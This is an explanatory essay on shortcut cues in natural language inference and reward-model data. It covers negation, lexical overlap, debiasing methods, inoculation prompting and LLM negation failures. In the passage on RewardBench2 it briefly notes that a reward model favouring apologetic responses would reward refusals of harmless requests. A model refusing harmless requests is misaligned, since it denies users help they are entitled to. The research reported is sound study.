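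Balancing the data avoids this drawback, but it doesn't make a model perform equally well on all pairs. When Joshi and colleagues trained RoBERTa only on high-overlap pairs, with the three labels equally common, it did poorly on low-overlap pairs, especially entailments. The same experiment with "!!" in place of high overlap showed no such difference. High-overlap entailments often depend on synonyms, while low-overlap ones may require knowledge that removing a correlation doesn't teach, such as that northern Canada is cold.

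The same need to represent "not" could explain why Mendelson and Belinkov found that probes could still extract cues after debiasing. Joshi and colleagues argue that an irrelevant cue should instead become harder to extract. The table compares needed and irrelevant cues by compression, which is higher when a probe can extract the cue more easily.

| Training method | Negation | Lexical overlap | Planted "!!" |
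|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.6 | 3.5 | 47.6 |
| Balanced subsample | 2.6 | 3.6 | 10.2 |
| Group DRO | 2.8 | 4.7 | 14.7 |
| Product of experts | 2.8 | 4.2 | 42.9 |
| Debiased focal loss | 2.9 | 3.9 | 48.5 |

The first three rows fit the explanation well. The last two fit it less well, because the product of experts barely reduced the readability of "!!" and the focal loss slightly increased it.

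A product of experts is a reasonable choice for a necessary cue because the bias model accounts only for what the cue predicts by itself. Suppose the bias model uses only the fact that 60% of hypotheses with "no" are contradictions and 20% have each of the other labels. If the premise mentions dogs and the hypothesis says there are no dogs, the whole pair might make contradiction 98% likely and the other labels 1% each. Dividing these probabilities by the bias model's and rescaling gives the main model's prediction, which is still 94% contradiction. If the premise instead says there are no dogs, and entailment is 98% likely, the main model gives entailment 99%. To get both pairs right, the main model still has to use "no" in combination with the premise.

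Necessary cues are also harder to test. An invariance test works for "horror" but not for "no", because changing "no" should often change the prediction. Researchers have to keep the cue and vary the text around it, which can introduce other difficulties. RoBERTa-large correctly classified 56.2% of the non-entailed pairs in HANS, but 93.6% of those with high overlap in MultiNLI's development set. HANS contains passives and other constructions that are rare in MultiNLI, so part of a low HANS score may reflect unfamiliar grammar, which a method that only removes the overlap cue can't fix.

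### What partial-input tests can show

Researchers often decide that a model needs debiasing because a hypothesis-only model does well on its training dataset. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested that inference in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. They trained one RoBERTa model on SNLI hypotheses alone, which scored 70%, and another on full pairs, which scored 91%. They then took test pairs that the hypothesis-only model or a simple word-based model had labelled correctly, and rewrote the premise so that the correct label changed. For example, one hypothesis is "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert." The original premise has her walking the ox in a green field, and the new one has her riding it through the Sahara, which turns a contradiction into an entailment.

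A model that relied only on the hypothesis would keep giving the old label. The full model instead got 76% to 90% right for five of the six possible label changes, but only 42% for neutral pairs that became entailments. There were just 50 pairs of each kind, but the low score is plausible because neutral hypotheses tend to contain extra details that a model may have learned to treat as unsupported. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a high hypothesis-only score is a warning that a model might be ignoring the premise, but doesn't prove that it is. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), which studies AI judges that look for the cause of an agent's failure, also distinguishes a cue that exists from one that models use.

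In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) found that how much models attend to the premise depends on the dataset. They replaced each premise with a random one from another pair, which should make nearly every pair neutral, or "not entailed" where there are only two labels. Then they measured how often a model gave up its earlier answer of entailment or contradiction. On RTE, an older and smaller inference dataset, models did so 97% to 100% of the time. On MultiNLI, twelve models ranged from 47% to 82%, so even the best one kept its answer 18% of the time after the premise was replaced.

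These results don't contradict Srikanth and Rudinger's, which came from SNLI. Elazar and colleagues left SNLI out because a random premise made the pair neutral in only 70% of the cases they checked. SNLI's captions describe so many men, women and dogs that two random sentences often seem to be about the same person or dog. A model that follows the overlap rule can also easily pass Elazar and colleagues' test without understanding either sentence. Random sentences share few words, so the model will stop predicting entailment.

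They also found that adding mismatched pairs, labelled neutral, to MultiNLI's training data raised T5-large's score on this test from 71.5% to 99.7% and left its ordinary accuracy at 89.3%. The model may have learned only that unrelated sentences are neutral, which would not help much on pairs like those in HANS.

A dataset can have a low hypothesis-only score and still contain spurious correlations. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, describe a version of SNLI with one code word added to each premise and another to each hypothesis. A in the premise and B in the hypothesis mean entailment, A and F mean contradiction, and A and D mean neutral. With suitable combinations for the other code words, each word occurs equally often with every label. A model that sees only one sentence therefore learns nothing about the label from its code word,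 but a model that sees both can predict the label from the code words without understanding either sentence.

They found a milder case in SNLI itself. A BERT model that saw only the hypothesis scored 70.1%. One that also saw the last noun of the premise scored 74.6%, so it solved 15% of the pairs the hypothesis-only model had missed. For the hypothesis "The young boy is crying", adding the noun "camera" correctly changed the prediction to contradiction, apparently because children in photographs tend to smile at the camera.

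Feng and colleagues call this an artifact because the noun looks useless to a person. That standard seems too strict for some of their examples. "Train" in a premise makes it more likely that a boy is playing with toys, so part of the gain may come from weak but real evidence. Where such a pattern is spurious, a product of experts with a hypothesis-only bias model would not remove it, because the noun is in the premise, which is not part of the bias model's input.

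## Do large language models still rely on these cues?

BERT and RoBERTa learned their cues by training on thousands of labeled examples from one dataset. Most people instead give a large language model a prompt, an instruction in plain text, and the model answers without further training. A prompted model has therefore had less opportunity to learn how crowd workers write contradictions, although its pretraining text may include copies of SNLI or MultiNLI. It can still learn a skew, as BERT did, if it is fine-tuned (trained further) on skewed data. Language models can also introduce cues of their own when they write or judge examples for training and testing other models.

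### Prompted models and the word "not"

HANS is a less informative test for prompted models than it was for BERT, because its sentences have been public since 2019 and models may have seen them in pretraining. Newly generated sentences avoid this risk. In *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026) generated simple problems about negation. Each gives an assumption, such as "John did not visit PlaceA", and a claim, such as "John visited PlaceA". The model answers true, false or unknown, which correspond to entailment, contradiction and neutral.

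A model that treated "not" as a sign of contradiction would call any claim with "did not" false. That is wrong when the assumption is also negated, because the claim then repeats it. Qwen3-8B was almost always right, whichever of the two sentences contained the negation. Phi-4 Mini made more mistakes when negation was present, but still got 90.5% right on problems like the one about John. When the claim described a different event, such as a visit to PlaceB, both models leaned towards "unknown", which is the correct answer.

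In a harder version, each problem had three assumptions, only one of which was about the event in the claim. Qwen3-8B got 98.9% of these problems right and Phi-4 Mini got 89.4%. Adding or removing "not" in an irrelevant assumption left Qwen3-8B's answer unchanged 98.9% of the time and Phi-4 Mini's 92.1%.

Doan and colleagues also copied parts of a model's internal state from one problem to another. If a part represents whether the claim is negated, copying it should change the answer in a predictable way. In every control test, the predicted answer appeared at least 88% of the time in Qwen3-8B and at least 77% of the time in Phi-4 Mini. Their findings about these internal states carried over only partly to a subset of MultiNLI, which has much more varied sentences.

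Only three of seven similarly sized open-weight models passed the behavioral tests, including these two. The other four scored below 60% when the claim and the assumption described different events. Such pairs often share most of their words, so those models may have relied on lexical overlap, but their scores alone can't show that.

### Repeating the answer to the opposite question

Prompted models do worse when they have to produce an answer themselves. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) pairs ordinary questions with negated ones. For example, it pairs "What is the capital of Spain?" with "What is not the capital of Spain?", which can be answered with any city except Madrid. The 105,048 pairs come from six benchmarks, four based on text and two on images.

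The table gives the percentage of cases in which a model repeated its answer when the question was negated, counting only questions it had first answered correctly. The text averages make the models easier to compare, because Llama and OLMo can't process images.

| Model | All six benchmarks | Four text benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | – | 71.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 60.9 | 60.9 |
| OLMo 3 7B | – | 54.0 |
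| Gemma 3 12B | 52.6 | 54.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.0 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 47.1 | 51.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.7 | 45.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.4 | 43.5 |

Larger Gemma models repeated themselves less, but the commercial models were not clearly better than the open ones. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 are recent, but neither is its developer's most capable model, so these figures may not apply to the strongest models.

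A model that answers "Madrid" to both questions gives the negation too little weight. This is nearly the opposite of using "no" as a cue for contradiction, which gives the negation too much weight and ignores the premise. Debiasing methods that make a model less sensitive to negation words would not help a model that already underweights them, and could make its failure worse.

Models repeated their original answer more often when they were more confident in it, and when it was the answer they favored for negated questions of the same kind. A model that tends to say "Paris" whenever a question asks what is not a capital will often be right about Spain and wrong about France. Some of the repetition may come from how strange the questions are. Hardly anyone asks what is not the capital of Spain, so a helpful assistant might assume the "not" is a mistake. But that doesn't easily explain why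 repetition was more common when models were more confident.

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, found a similar failure in sentence completion. They gave six open-weight models prompts such as "An animal that cannot fly is a" and compared the scores of two possible next words, one correct and one that would be correct without the negation. The models preferred the correct word in only 45% to 58% of the negated prompts, close to chance, but in 92% to 97% of the positive ones.

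Adding the negation shifted the models' preference towards the correct word in at least 95% of the pairs, so they had not simply missed it, but the shift was often too small to make them prefer that word. Zhou and colleagues traced much of the problem to attention, the mechanism that carries information from one word to another. In the later layers, it promoted words that usually go with the negated concept, such as "bird" with "fly". When they blocked this attention, accuracy on negated prompts rose to between 64% and 69%. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they use the layer that worked best for each model on the same prompts.

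The association between "fly" and "bird" works like a shortcut, but it comes from ordinary text rather than from annotators' habits. The format of the task also seems to matter. A Qwen3 model answered only 55.7% of Zhou and colleagues' negated prompts correctly, while Qwen3-8B was nearly perfect on Doan and colleagues' simplest problems. Comparing two sentences in the prompt may be easier than overriding an association from pretraining.

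Training on negated questions can fix the repetition but create a new shortcut. Yoon and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on questions from one of their benchmarks. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning raised the rate at which the model changed its answer under negation from 58.1% to 96.8% on that benchmark, but the model had learned to give the same few answers to almost everything. Their measure of answer diversity, one minus the share of the most common answer, fell from 91% to 8%. When the original answer was also the model's usual answer to negated questions, the rate of changed answers fell from 34.2% to 18.8%.

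Their own method amplifies the change that negation already makes to the model's scores until another answer scores highest. The required margin is larger when the model was originally more confident. The method raised the rate of changed answers to 96.6% on the training benchmark and from 46.9% to 85.0% on the other five, while diversity stayed at 87% and 76%, respectively.

### Telling the model about the correlation during training

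A company that fine-tunes a language model on its own data may know that the data are skewed but have nothing better. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) proposed a remedy for such cases in *Inoculation Prompting*. They add a description of the unwanted pattern to every training prompt and leave it out when they use the model.

One of their tests used restaurant reviews with sentiment scores from 0 to 4. They selected training reviews so that those mentioning ambiance always scored 3 or 4 and all others scored 0, 1 or 2. Each prompt listed the review's topics, such as "food, service", which made the correlation easier to learn. They reversed the correlation in the test data. Llama 3 8B Instruct learned to predict the score from training prompts that included a sentence such as "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews."

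Without that sentence, the model relied on the correlation and lost accuracy on the reversed test. The best of six versions of the sentence recovered most of the lost accuracy, and even the worst did much better than changing only the test prompt. All results are averages over at least ten training runs. Equivalent sentences about food or shoe size worked much worse, so the effect depends on naming the right cue, not just on using different prompts in training and testing. The method also worked in a second experiment, where mentions of food predicted the score and the prompts did not list the topics.

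Wichers and colleagues explain the effect with a small model. Let $t$ measure how strongly a language model follows the correlation. Before training, its value is $t_0$ with an ordinary prompt and $t_s$ with the added sentence, and the training data reward a value of $t^*$. After training with the sentence, the value under an ordinary prompt is

$$t_{\text{after}} = t_0 + k\,(t^* - t_s)$$

where $k$ is the share of the change that carries over from one prompt to the other. In a separate test with GPT-4.1 mini, $k$ was usually close to 1.

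Let $t$ be the average difference in predicted score between reviews that mention ambiance and other reviews. If all the allowed scores are equally common, the difference in the training data is 3.5 − 1 = 2.5 points. With ordinary training, a model that starts at $t = 0$ learns the full 2.5 points. If the added sentence alone makes $t = 2$, training adds only the remaining 0.5, and with $k = 1$, $t$ under an ordinary prompt is also 0.5. If the sentence makes $t = 3$, training reduces the difference by 0.5, and the model ends up rating ambiance reviews 0.5 points too low.

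The formula also suggests a way to choose the sentence before training, by checking which version makes the untrained model follow the spurious correlation most strongly. Across all the sentences Wichers and colleagues tried on the restaurant reviews, this measure had a correlation of 0.90 with accuracy after training. In their experiments on other unwanted behavior, the correlation was weaker, at 0.57 to 0.69.

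### How this compares with a bias model

Inoculation prompting and a product of experts work for much the same reason. In both, something else already accounts for the cue during training, so learning it does little to reduce the model's loss. A product of experts uses a separate bias model for this, while inoculation prompting uses the language model's own response to an instruction. Both methods can overcorrect, so that the model learns to use the cue in reverse, if the bias model is overconfident or the instruction is too strong.

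Both methods can also remove genuine evidence along with the cue. In the test with GPT-4.1 mini, Wichers and colleagues used training responses that were both empathetic and playful, but wanted the model to learn only the empathy. Asking for playful responses during training prevented it from learning playfulness, but also empathy, probably because playful responses tend to be empathetic. In sentiment classification, a weak bias model causes the same problem when it learns "dreadful", which is genuine evidence of sentiment, as well as the cue "horror".

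A bias model stays frozen, while training can change how a language model responds to an inoculation instruction. In preliminary experiments on two other kinds of unwanted behavior, inoculation seemed to protect less when training lasted longer. A bias model like TinyBERT can also pick up cues that nobody has noticed, which an instruction can't describe. Finally, inoculation requires a language model that follows the instruction, and some models without instruction training do not.

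Inoculation can also leave the correlation available to the model. When Wichers and colleagues told the models at test time that reviews mentioning ambiance have higher sentiment, the model trained with inoculation relied on the correlation more than the model trained without inoculation. This matters little if a company controls its own prompts, but more if users can write them.

Wichers and colleagues did not compare inoculation prompting with a product of experts, so it's unclear which works better on the same data. Inoculation prompting is much easier to set up, and they found no significant loss of performance when they used it on data without the unwanted pattern. But their evidence on spurious correlations comes from one 8-billion-parameter model and correlations that had no exceptions in training. Natural cues are weaker, and a training prompt that overstates them might make the model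 overcorrect.

### Inference data that models write or judge

Proebsting and Poliak found that inference data written by models from 2023 can contain stronger cues than data written by crowd workers. Newer models may write more varied sentences, but researchers still need to test each new dataset for these cues.

Testing models on the hypotheses alone can miss cues such as word overlap. On *SEA-NLI*, models that saw only the hypotheses did worse than guessing, but a simple rule based on word overlap beat guessing. The rule labels the pairs with the most overlap as entailments, those with the least as neutral and the rest as contradictions. It scored a weighted F1 of 57% on the unfiltered data, 54% on the normal version of the benchmark and 40% on the hard version, where guessing would give about 33%. A prompted model's score on the normal version could therefore come partly from overlap.

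Researchers also use language models to check labels, but the models make mistakes. *UNMASK* compared several models as judges on 1,350 inference pairs from a dataset known for disagreement between annotators. For each pair, a judge had to accept or reject each of the three possible labels. Gemini Flash agreed with the human majority in 81.6% of these decisions and Qwen3-32B in 80.3%. Since two of the three labels are always wrong, a judge that rejected everything would score 66.7%, which is what Llama 3.3 70B scored. These mistakes may not come from cues, because people also disagree about many of the pairs. But if a judge's mistakes follow a cue, filtering data with that judge will strengthen that cue in the data.

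### Length, formatting and refusals in preference data

Developers train language models partly with reward models, which score responses to a prompt. The data for training and testing reward models consist of preferred and rejected responses, so they can contain spurious correlations too. *UNMASK* applied its automatic search for cues to RewardBench2, a benchmark for reward models, and found spurious correlations in five of the benchmark's six parts.

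The next table shows some of the cues. The last column follows from the odds ratios that *UNMASK* reports.

| Part of the benchmark | Cue in the response | Preferred, with cue | Preferred, without cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | More than 300 words | 18% | 58% |
| Focus | More than three bullet points | 19% | 59% |
| Safety | "Sorry" or another apology | 89% | 24% |
| Safety | "Cannot", "can't" or "unable" | 67% | 17% |
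| Math | "Let me help you solve this step by step" | 86% | 21% |
| Factuality | Section headings | 47% | 24% |

Not all of these cues are spurious under the causal definition. If someone asks for another person's private information, declining makes the response good, and changing the refusal to an answer would change which response is better. The apology is spurious, since a polite refusal and a blunt one are equally safe. A reward model that learned to prefer any apologetic response would also reward refusals of harmless requests.

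The math phrase is a clearer case, because announcing a step-by-step solution doesn't make the solution correct. Whichever language model wrote many of the correct answers may simply use the phrase often. If so, the phrase resembles an annotation artifact, except that it comes from a model's writing patterns instead of a crowd worker's.

Length is harder to judge. A long response may be worse because it wanders off the subject, in which case the length is only a result of the real fault. But a reward model could then do well on the Focus part just by penalizing long responses. *UNMASK* presents these findings as a rediscovery of known biases in reward models, yet the bias usually reported is a preference for longer responses. That bias would lower a model's score on Focus, where the longer responses are mostly the rejected ones.

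*UNMASK* tested no reward model on these data, so it's unknown whether any reward model uses these cues. To find out, researchers could make the same kind of edit as in the paper's inference experiments. They could cut a long response to under 300 words without changing its content, or remove the apology from a refusal, and see whether the reward model's score changes.
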